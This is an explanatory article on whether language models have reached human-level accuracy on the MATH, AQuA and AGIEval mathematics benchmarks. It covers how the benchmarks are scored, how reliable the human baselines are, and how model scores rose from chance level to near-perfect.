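# Whether language models have reached human-level accuracy on the MATH, AQuA and AGIEval mathematics benchmarks

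## What the three benchmarks contain and how they are scored

MATH, AQuA-RAT (AQuA for short) and AGIEval are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored correct answers that researchers use to test language models. Their mathematics is the kind found in school, admission tests and competitions for teenagers. Researchers have also published human scores on these questions, and these human baselines have often served as targets for models. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 still scored below most of them. The strongest models now answer nearly every MATH question correctly. Whether that amounts to human-level accuracy depends a good deal on what the questions are and how a program marks the answers.

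### MATH and its 500-problem subset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder, invitation-only AIME. They put 7,500 in a training set and 5,000 in a test set. MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics. Most of the problems require heuristics for finding an approach because they can't be solved just by applying a standard school formula.

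The MATH problems fall into seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus) and five levels of difficulty. Levels are relative to the subject, so the easiest precalculus problems are level 1 even though precalculus is harder than prealgebra overall. The first questions on the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while AIME questions are level 5. Every problem has a full written solution. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so a text-only model can attempt the geometry problems.

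In one short example, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. How many different pairs can he choose? Two yellow marbles make one pair, and choosing two different colours from the four gives $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ more, so the answer is 7.

Scoring on MATH counts only the final answer. Each stored solution has this answer inside a LaTeX command, `\boxed{}`, and the marking program compares it with the contents of the same command in the model's output. A plain comparison of characters would reject many correct answers, so Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the stored answers to fixed conventions, such as simplifying fractions for probabilities and ordering polynomials from the highest power down. The program also ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order,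 so that $4(x+1)(x-1)$ matches $4(x-1)(x+1)$. These rules cover nearly all equivalent forms, but not every one. Some later marking programs reject fewer correct answers because they use computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal, so the same outputs can get slightly different scores from different programs.

Many recent MATH scores come from MATH-500, a random selection of only 500 of the 5,000 test problems. These 500 remained after Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) moved the other 4,500 into their training data for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They needed the extra problems to train a model to check solutions line by line, for which they paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model.

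Because the 500 problems were selected at random, a model's score on MATH-500 should be close to its score on the full test set, but it is less precise. Each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error is about 2.2 points on 500 problems and about 0.7 on 5,000. If a model is trained on those step labels, only MATH-500 is still a fair test of it, because its training data includes the other 4,500 test problems.

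### AQuA

AQuA is older, and its problems are mostly easier. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, began with 34,202 multiple-choice questions like those in the GMAT and the GRE, the American admission tests for business school and graduate school. They then had crowdworkers write another 70,318 questions, about two-thirds of the collection. For each new question, a worker saw five of the original ones, chose one and wrote a similar question with a different answer and explanation.

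Each AQuA question has five options, one of them correct, and a "rationale", a short written solution (the "RAT" in AQUA-RAT). In a typical example from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AQUA-RAT*, a grocery sells ice for $1.25 a bag and makes 20% profit, and the solver must find its total profit on 500 bags. In the rationale, 20% of $1.25 is $0.25, which multiplied by 500 gives $125, option A. The wording is ambiguous. If the 20% were a markup on the shop's cost, the profit would be about $104, but that figure isn't among the options, so the 20% must be a share of the selling price.

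Options can also help more directly. Another AQuA question asks for the function $p$ for which $p(a) - p(b) = p(a-b)$ always holds. The solver can test the options in turn, as the rationale does, and find that $x^2$ fails and $x/2$ works, without deriving the function from scratch. A blind guess is right one time in five, so the useful part of the AQuA scale starts at 20%, whereas guessing rarely succeeds on MATH, which has no options. The AQuA score is the share of questions on which the chosen option matches the answer key, the benchmark's stored list of correct answers, and the rationale is not scored.

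Some crowdworkers changed little more than the numbers in a seed question. This created a risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. Ling and colleagues held out 250 questions for development and 250 for testing, found the training questions most similar to each one by counting the characters that differed, and removed the replicas by hand. The files that Hugging Face distributes contain 254 test questions rather than the 250 described in the paper, and most published AQuA scores are based on 254.

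### AGIEval and the overlap

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft project, contains 8,062 questions in 20 tasks, in English and Chinese. The questions come from exams people take for university admission, law school, the civil service and so on. The benchmark excludes questions that need a human marker, leaving only multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, and fill-in-the-blank questions by exact match with the stored answer.

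Five of AGIEval's 20 tasks test mathematics. SAT-Math has 220 questions from the American college admission test. Two tasks come from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. One has 351 multiple-choice questions, and the other has 118 fill-in-the-blank questions. The remaining two tasks are the 254 test questions from AQuA and a sample of 1,000 problems from MATH.

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *AGIEval*, print an SAT item together with GPT-4's solution. The solver must find the pair $(x, y)$ that satisfies

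$$3x + 4y = -23, \qquad 2y - x = -19.$$

GPT-4 rewrote the second equation as $x = 2y + 19$ and substituted this into the first to get $10y + 57 = -23$. It found $y = -8$ and then $x = 3$, and picked option B, $(3, -8)$.

The printed Gaokao example is much harder. The line $x = a$ meets the two asymptotes of the hyperbola $x^2/a^2 - y^2/b^2 = 1$ at $D$ and $E$, and the triangle $ODE$, where $O$ is the origin, has area 8. Test-takers must choose the smallest possible focal length from 4, 8, 16 and 32. The asymptotes are $y = \pm(b/a)x$, so $D$ and $E$ are at heights $b$ and $-b$, and the triangle's area is $ab = 8$. The focal length is $2\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Since $a^2 + b^2 \geq 2ab = 16$, the focal length is at least 8. It equals 8 when $a = b$, so the answer is again B.

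Almost two-thirds of AGIEval's mathematics questions (1,254 of 1,943) come from MATH and AQuA. Only the 689 SAT and Gaokao questions add new material. A model that improves on MATH and AQuA therefore improves on AGIEval's mathematics almost automatically, so good results on all three benchmarks are not independent of one another. A "MATH score" can refer to the full 5,000 test problems, AGIEval's 1,000 or the 500 in MATH-500.

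### How to read a reported score

All of these scores measure final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the final answer matches the key, regardless of the reasoning. This rule is objective and easy to apply, but it gives credit to some invalid solutions. One MATH problem is to minimise $(a^2 + b^2)/(a - b)$ for positive $a$ and $b$ with $a > b$ and $ab = 8$. Hendrycks and colleagues show a solution by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that strings together false inequalities but ends with the correct answer, 8, in the box, so a program that checks only the box gives it full credit. Olympiads instead use proof grading, in which a marker reads the whole argument.

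A model can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, as GPT-4 did when solving the SAT equations. In AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues prompted the model to think step by step, then fed its explanation back and asked for the answer. On AQuA, with no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 40.6% when it answered directly and 73.2% with a chain of thought. An AQuA score for a model of that generation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. This is mostly not a problem with later systems, because developers train these "reasoning models" to produce a long chain of thought before every answer.

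The number of attempts matters as well. Pass@1 is the success rate when the model gets a single attempt at each problem. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The terms come from research on programming, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate them. Let the model make $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ turn out to be correct. Then

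$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all wrong. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is already about 92%. Chen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in practice: their Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming tasks with one attempt each and 70.2% within 100.

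Pass@k overstates a model's accuracy when the correct attempt can't be identified without the answer key. A system can use many attempts fairly if it submits one answer without seeing the key, such as the most frequent answer. Lightman and colleagues did this with 1,860 attempts per problem and reached 69.6% on MATH-500. When their step-checking model chose the attempt instead, accuracy rose to 78.2%. Neither figure is a pass@1 score, because both methods draw on many attempts per problem.

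The last term is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level observed on it. If the models are indistinguishable but score in the middle of the scale, the paper calls this stagnation. The definition does not involve human performance, so models can exceed a human baseline on a benchmark that still separates them from one another. The highest achievable score need not be exactly 100%, since some stored answers are wrong.

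MATH-500 looks saturated. In the *MATH-500 Benchmark* comparison by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, OpenAI's GPT-5 ranks first with 99.4% and two other models score 99.2%, a difference of one problem in 500. Those models are from 2025, and newer ones often have no figure. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) states that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MATH-500 score. The paper interprets many such gaps as a deliberate choice in favour of harder tests, but adds that a developer may omit a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

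### The published human scores

Zhong and colleagues list two human scores for each task, "average" and "top". The MATH scores come from a small trial that Hendrycks and colleagues ran with university students. For the other tests, Zhong and colleagues estimated the scores by converting the exam results of average test takers and of the top 1% to a scale of 100.

| Test | Answer format | Human "average" | Human "top" |
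|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | free answer | 40 | 90 |
| AQuA | five options | 85 | 100 |
| SAT-Math | four options | 66 | 94 |
| Gaokao mathematics (both tasks) | four options, or a blank to fill | 73 | 96 |

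## Three answers to the question and where they part

GPT-5's 99.4% on MATH-500 is well above both human figures for MATH, 40% and 90%. People who accept such numbers still disagree about whether models have reached human level in this kind of mathematics. One group says models reached it some time ago and have moved on to harder problems. Another says the human figures are too poor to support either answer. A third accepts that models are as accurate as people, but thinks accuracy was always just a proxy for something more important, such as reliability or understanding. Most of these people were writing about benchmarks or mathematics in general, so their arguments don't all apply equally well to MATH, AQuA and AGIEval.

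### Models have passed human level

The bluntest version is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Its first technical finding is that AI is "surpassing human-level performance". To support this, the report plots the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline on eleven benchmarks, including MATH and AIME. Models had passed the baseline on several older benchmarks, and during 2025 they reached or came close to it on AIME.

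When a model's score is expressed as a percentage of a human baseline, the apparent size of its lead depends heavily on which people set the baseline. A perfect score on MATH is 111% of a baseline of 90 but 250% of a baseline of 40.

Evidence beyond the older tests also supports this case. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023, came close to the best high-school contestants in 2025, and began to solve open problems on their own in 2026. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. Systems that can do this are probably at least as good as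 a university student at competition questions for teenagers.

That would be strange but not impossible, because AI abilities are uneven. Stanford HAI also reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Reading clocks tests vision, though, and there is less evidence of such unevenness in written mathematics. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham mentions a grade-school word problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. Burnham adds that people get it wrong too, and that such cases are becoming harder to find.

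Burnham mainly argues that the usual design for reasoning benchmarks, a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours, is obsolete because models now do too well on such tasks. MATH, AQuA and AGIEval all follow this design. One alternative is to pose problems whose solutions a computer can check but that no person has solved. The human baseline on such a test is therefore zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since built a benchmark of this kind, called FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a set of 68 problems, all open in August 2026 and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs.

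Careful supporters limit their claim. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places models on a scale of human expertise, with the leading ones at the level of domain experts. It explains that this means matching or exceeding experts' accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks, and that models don't exceed experts in every respect. This limited claim is hard to reject for MATH, provided the human scores are a meaningful baseline.

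### The human figures are too weak

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 surpassed average human performance in mathematics competitions. In the same paper, they qualified this by calling their figures for human performance "a useful approximation" that doesn't fully represent what test-takers know and can do.

The most detailed criticism of such comparisons comes from language tests. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and the best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. They found that the people and the systems had mostly not taken the same test. On one task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. The human score for most tasks came from a majority vote among several workers, but for one it was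 the average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and badly paid workers may not have tried hard. They concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance, and that nobody could claim the opposite either.

They applied this doubt unevenly. They set mathematics aside because systems scored only 54.2% on MathQA, a set of word problems, against 87% for people. But if human scores are too uncertain to support claims that models have outperformed people, the same may be true of claims that models have fallen short, including the 2023 reports about GPT-4 on AQuA.

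Many benchmark papers have a weak human baseline or none. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers on language-model benchmarks and found that 146 compared models with people and 305 didn't. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit. That omission is serious for exam questions because time pressure is part of what makes an exam difficult.

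Even in a well-run trial, whether a model reaches human level depends on the choice of human baseline. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which around forty very strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions from FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark than MATH. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best AI system on FrontierMath, scored above the average team but below the combined score of all the teams. If the combined score credits every question that at least one team solved, it is the human counterpart of pass@8, and comparing it with a model's single attempt is unfair to the model.

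A person can also lose marks by disagreeing with the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) examined nine benchmarks and found that participants agreed with the key only 69.7% of the time on average. This matters less in mathematics, where a person who disagrees with a correct key is wrong.

The critics do have remedies. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to keep people as the reference but drop the single average from a convenient group. They rate a question by the share $p$ of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

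$$L = -\log_B p.$$

If the base $B$ is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer one at level 2. "Human level" then becomes a position on a scale instead of a single threshold. Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from real results, including those of the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. They could check this method only by predicting results for groups that had taken the tests.

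*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more direct comparison, in which a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the models. None of AGIEval's human figures for mathematics comes from a study like this.

### Accuracy was a stand-in for something else

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) object to the way researchers retire benchmarks. When scores level off at around 90 to 95%, researchers assume that the remaining errors come from faulty questions and move on to a harder test, which leaves little reason to check whether any of those errors are real mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from parts of fifteen older benchmarks and found that the models of January 2025 still made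 real mistakes on simple problems. They propose calling a model reliable on a type of task only when it answers every well-posed question correctly, or very nearly every one.

This could matter when a job takes several calculations. If a model gets each of ten calculations right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. At 99.4% accuracy per calculation, it gets all ten right about 94% of the time.

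Vendrow and colleagues are asking models to meet the standard we expect of a calculator. Most people would fail it badly, since Zhong and colleagues put the average test-taker at 85 on AQuA. Vendrow and colleagues' argument is compatible with the claim that models have reached human accuracy, and suggests that human accuracy was too low a target. Their fifteen benchmarks also don't include MATH, AQuA or AGIEval.

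Other people think the understanding behind accuracy is what matters. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics.

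The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. An AI company can now produce a solution and announce it in a rush, without the slow work that turned solutions into shared knowledge, so they think a solution is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) adds that people who lack the understanding can't work out which answers they need.

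The declaration is about research and what *people* come to understand. It doesn't deny that models understand mathematics, and it doesn't address tests for teenagers. The idea that carries over to MATH is that a proxy that works for people may fail for machines. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) makes this argument about the bar exam. A student who does well on it will probably be a competent lawyer, because it was designed to test people, but the same score from a model may not predict the same competence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) asks what justifies inferring "mathematical reasoning abilities" from a high benchmark score.

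Mathematicians are divided on the declaration. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, but Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) why he declined. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who want to understand in order to solve problems. For the second group, the solution is itself the goal. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts the objections "will not age well", pointing out that mathematicians already rely on computer-assisted proofs and on arguments too long for any one person to absorb. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but asks why anyone should assume AI will become excellent at proving theorems without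 ever understanding them.

### The questions in dispute

*Do models exceed the human figures?* This is the easiest question to settle, because it only requires looking up scores. On MATH, they do. They can't exceed *every* published figure, though, because AGIEval's "top" figure for AQuA is 100, which a model can at best equal. Poor results from current models on AQuA or the Gaokao questions would count against those who say that models have passed human level. Good results would do little to change the other two groups' views, since neither denies that models score highly.

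The sceptics' case was strongest when models scored close to the human figures. GPT-4's 47.7% on MATH was only 7.7 points above the average human figure of 40%, so a modest error in that figure could have reversed the result. A model that scores 99.4% can trail any group of people by at most 0.6 points, however wrong the human figure of 90% may be. A large, representative trial of human solvers could still change the conclusion. If strong solvers with plenty of time also scored about 99%, models would have matched the best people on MATH without passing them. If even the strongest solvers stayed near 90%, the sceptics would have little reason left to dispute the baseline.

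One disagreement is over whether models and people are tested under the same conditions. People take exams once, against the clock, and usually without help. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI is quoted as saying that the company's model worked on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician replied that models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best, which contestants can't do. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisation couldn't validate the AI companies' methods.

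Independent testing would help here. Nature reported on the second round of First Proof, which tests models on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. In the first round, anyone could run a model, and nobody could independently rule out human help. In the second, the organisers ran the models without human help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. The sceptics should concede if models kept their lead in a similar test that included human contestants, and the models' supporters should concede if that lead disappeared once models had only one attempt and the same time limit as the humans.

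Wrong answer keys and leaked questions tend to distort scores in opposite directions. A wrong key usually lowers a good solver's score, while a leak inflates a model's. Those who say models have reached human-level accuracy would have to back down if models did much worse on new questions of the same difficulty and people didn't. If models did just as well on the new questions, leaks would no longer be a good reason to doubt their scores. Perfect scores on corrected questions over many runs would answer Vendrow and colleagues' objection.

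Proof grading can help settle whether a right answer shows reasoning, and so can altering a problem so that a memorised method fails. If models often reached correct answers through invalid steps, and did so more than people do, the claim of human-level accuracy would be true but rather uninteresting. Sound arguments on unfamiliar problems would remove most of the doubt about whether benchmark scores reflect reasoning. They wouldn't satisfy the Fields medallists, who already accept that models can solve hard problems. Persuading them would take evidence that people are coming to understand more mathematics through AI's solutions, which benchmark scores can't provide.

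## How model scores rose from chance to the top of the scale

AQuA's first published scores were no better than guessing. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues tested three versions of the neural network then standard for turning one text into another, which scored 20.8%, 20.4% and 20.2% on questions with five options. The simplest version often wrote little more than "Answer should be D".

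Ling and colleagues' own model answered 91 of the 250 test questions correctly (36.4%). It wrote a small program alongside its rationale, choosing from 22 operations such as adding, dividing and counting combinations. It could store and reuse intermediate results, and one operation checked the computed value against the five answer options. Most of the questions it got right needed only one or two operations. In one, Billy cuts each cake into 10 slices and has 120 slices, and the model divides 120 by 10 to get 12 cakes. Ling and colleagues considered longer solutions an unsolved problem.

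The first scores on MATH were lower still. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), scored highest, solving about 15% of level 1 problems and 4% of level 5 problems. In another experiment, they gave a smaller GPT-2 the whole written solution except for the final answer. It got only about 40% right, even though many solutions make the answer obvious by that point.

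### The forecast of 10^35 parameters

Bigger GPT-2 models did slightly better, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how big a model would have to be to reach 40%. They assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters, and arrived at about $10^{35}$ parameters. The smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce this figure. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, which gives

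$$\frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 1.28 \text{ points per tenfold increase.}$$

The remaining 33.1 points would then take about 26 more tenfold increases, and $1.5 \times 10^9 \times 10^{26}$ is roughly $10^{35}$.

In June 2022, a model with 540 billion parameters scored 50.3%. It was smaller than the extrapolation required by a factor of about $10^{23}$.

The line was based on little data. It extrapolated a difference of 1.5 points over 26 orders of magnitude, and each score had a standard error of about 0.3 points. The bigger problem with treating it as a forecast is that it assumed only model size would change, while everything else stayed fixed, including the training data and the way the model produced an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves concluded that relying on size alone would be impractical and that researchers would need new algorithms.

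The paper that introduced MATH also suggested that training on mathematics exercises could raise scores without a larger model. Its training collection contained over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million generated with the software Mathematica. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that trained on this collection did about as well on MATH as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that hadn't.

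Professional forecasters were also too pessimistic. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, describes a contest that opened in August 2021 with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The forecasters expected a best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high at the time. The actual best score, 50.3%, came out on the day the 2022 forecasts fell due. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate prediction, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of what the group expected for 2026.

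Steinhardt's next forecast was much better. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best score in June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution, slightly below the median.

### Training on mathematics, and voting

Google's Minerva scored the 50.3%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made it by further training PaLM, a general language model, on a collection of 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all from mathematical web pages and scientific preprints. They cleaned the web pages while keeping the formulas intact. They trained models of three sizes, and their MATH results separate the effect of the extra training from that of size.

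| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM model, which had more than sixty times as many parameters. A straight line through the smallest and largest PaLM models, drawn by Hendrycks and colleagues' method, rises by about 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 40% between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ parameters. That is far fewer than the $10^{35}$ they estimated but still impractical, so their warning about relying on size alone holds up well.

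The last column comes from having the model solve each problem many times (64 times for the largest model, 256 for the others) and submitting the most common answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that this helps because there are many ways to get a question wrong and usually very few ways to get it right. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but a vote over enough attempts will almost always succeed. But if a consistent misunderstanding produces the same wrong answer in 40% of attempts, that answer will almost always win the vote, making voting less accurate than a single attempt.

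### GPT-4 against the human figures

By 2023, GPT-4 could come close to Minerva's result on MATH without majority voting. Zhong and colleagues tested it on AGIEval with four kinds of prompt, and its best scores on the mathematics tasks were 74.0% on AQuA, 47.7% on MATH, 95.0% on SAT-Math, 50.7% on the multiple-choice Gaokao questions and 16.1% on the fill-in-the-blank Gaokao questions.

Taking the best of four results slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy. Its MATH score ranged from 15.1% to 47.7% depending on the prompt, and the two lowest scores came from prompts that included solved examples. Zhong and colleagues had access to GPT-4 only through a chat interface, where they noticed that models had trouble following the pattern of the examples. The low scores probably reflect this trouble more than GPT-4's mathematical ability.

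GPT-4 beat three of the ten human figures for these tasks: the average on MATH and both figures on SAT-Math. It beat the SAT "top" figure of 94 by about two questions out of 220, well within the margin of error. On AQuA it scored 11 points below the average human figure.

GPT-4 did worst on the Gaokao fill-in-the-blank questions, where it got 19 of 118 right, against a human average of 73. This was partly because the questions had no answer options, since GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice Gaokao questions. It's still hard to say whether a model is at human level in school mathematics when it beats top students on one country's admission test but fails another country's.

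Other models of the time scored lower. ChatGPT got 31.9% on AQuA when it answered without writing out steps, less than the specialised model of 2017 had scored.

### Checking each step

Majority voting ignores how good the solutions are. A verifier can in principle find the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. The step-checking verifier that Lightman and colleagues built from GPT-4 in 2023 beat majority voting on MATH-500 by almost nine points.

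The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score for the solution is the product of these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

A single doubtful step is enough to give a long solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18.

Lightman and colleagues also trained a verifier only on whether each solution's final answer was right. It did just slightly better than voting, and the step-by-step verifier's lead over it grew as the number of attempts increased. This is probably because a wrong final answer doesn't show where the mistake is, and a right answer can come from bad reasoning, which the simpler verifier then learns to reward.

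The two large verifiers had trained on different sets of solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large verifier in place of human labellers, and the model trained on step labels again did better. They also estimated that labels were about 2.6 times as useful when concentrated on wrong solutions that the verifier had rated highly.

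This method took a lot of computation because it needed 1,860 attempts at every problem. It also didn't improve the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues called training that model by reinforcement learning "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out of their work.

### Reasoning models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. MATH-style problems suit this well because a program can check the answers, so nobody has to label each attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one version, called GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, each solution receives a reward $r_i$, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

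$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Training then makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Rare successes on hard problems therefore get a large weight. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

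In *DeepSeekMath*, another trained model provides the rewards, and one variant rewards each step instead of only the whole solution. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek later used GRPO with predefined rules to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025.

The big jump on MATH came a few months before R1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with a single attempt per problem, passing the "top" human figure of 90%. A preview version of o1 scored 85.5%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, scored 60.3%.

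A single attempt by o1 could use a lot of computation. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at test time, and it generally tested o1 at the maximum test-time setting. Minerva had used its extra computation to generate many short answers, whereas o1 could use it to generate one long answer. Generating many answers and choosing among them still helped on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

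Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the progress since 2022, because models have also become much better before that stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 82.0% on MATH for Nvidia's base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Four rival base models scored between 57.6% and 68.4%. Nvidia's model has 550 billion parameters, almost the same number as the largest Minerva, and uses only about a tenth of them for each token. Minerva scored 33.6% under the same conditions, with four solved examples in the prompt and one answer per problem. Some of the gain over Minerva may come from training data that includes MATH problems, but very little of it can come from size.

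### After the laboratories moved on

When OpenAI announced o1, it also wrote that leading models now did so well on MATH that the benchmark could no longer be used to distinguish them. Two independent evaluators kept testing models on it for a while. The highest score is the 99.4% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-5 on MATH-500. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) reports 96.0% for GPT-5 and a top score of 96.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Despite the name, Vals AI drew its own sample of 500 problems and used its own prompt, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

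Such scores were common on the Vals AI list by January 2026, when 59 of its 60 entries scored above 40% and 26 scored above 90%. One of those 26, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT OSS 20B, scored 94.2%, compared with 90.4% for o1. Its listed price was about one two-hundredth of o1's.

Some of the remaining errors are real. Vals AI prints a model's answer to a problem that asks for

$$\frac{1}{\cos^2 10^\circ} + \frac{1}{\sin^2 20^\circ} + \frac{1}{\sin^2 40^\circ}.$$

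The model correctly rewrote this as $3 + \cot^2 20^\circ + \cot^2 40^\circ + \cot^2 80^\circ$ and estimated the three squares as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to about 9, but the model got 8 and so answered 11 instead of 12.

Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses only the 1,324 test problems at MATH's hardest level, because the models of the time hadn't saturated them. These problems are probably saturated now. GPT-5's 99.4% means it got three of 500 problems wrong. About 132 of those 500 should be level 5, so even if all three errors were among them, GPT-5 would have got about 98% of them right. On a newer contest, the 2025 AIME, Epoch AI found that the best models of that year scored above 95% on all but the hardest problems.

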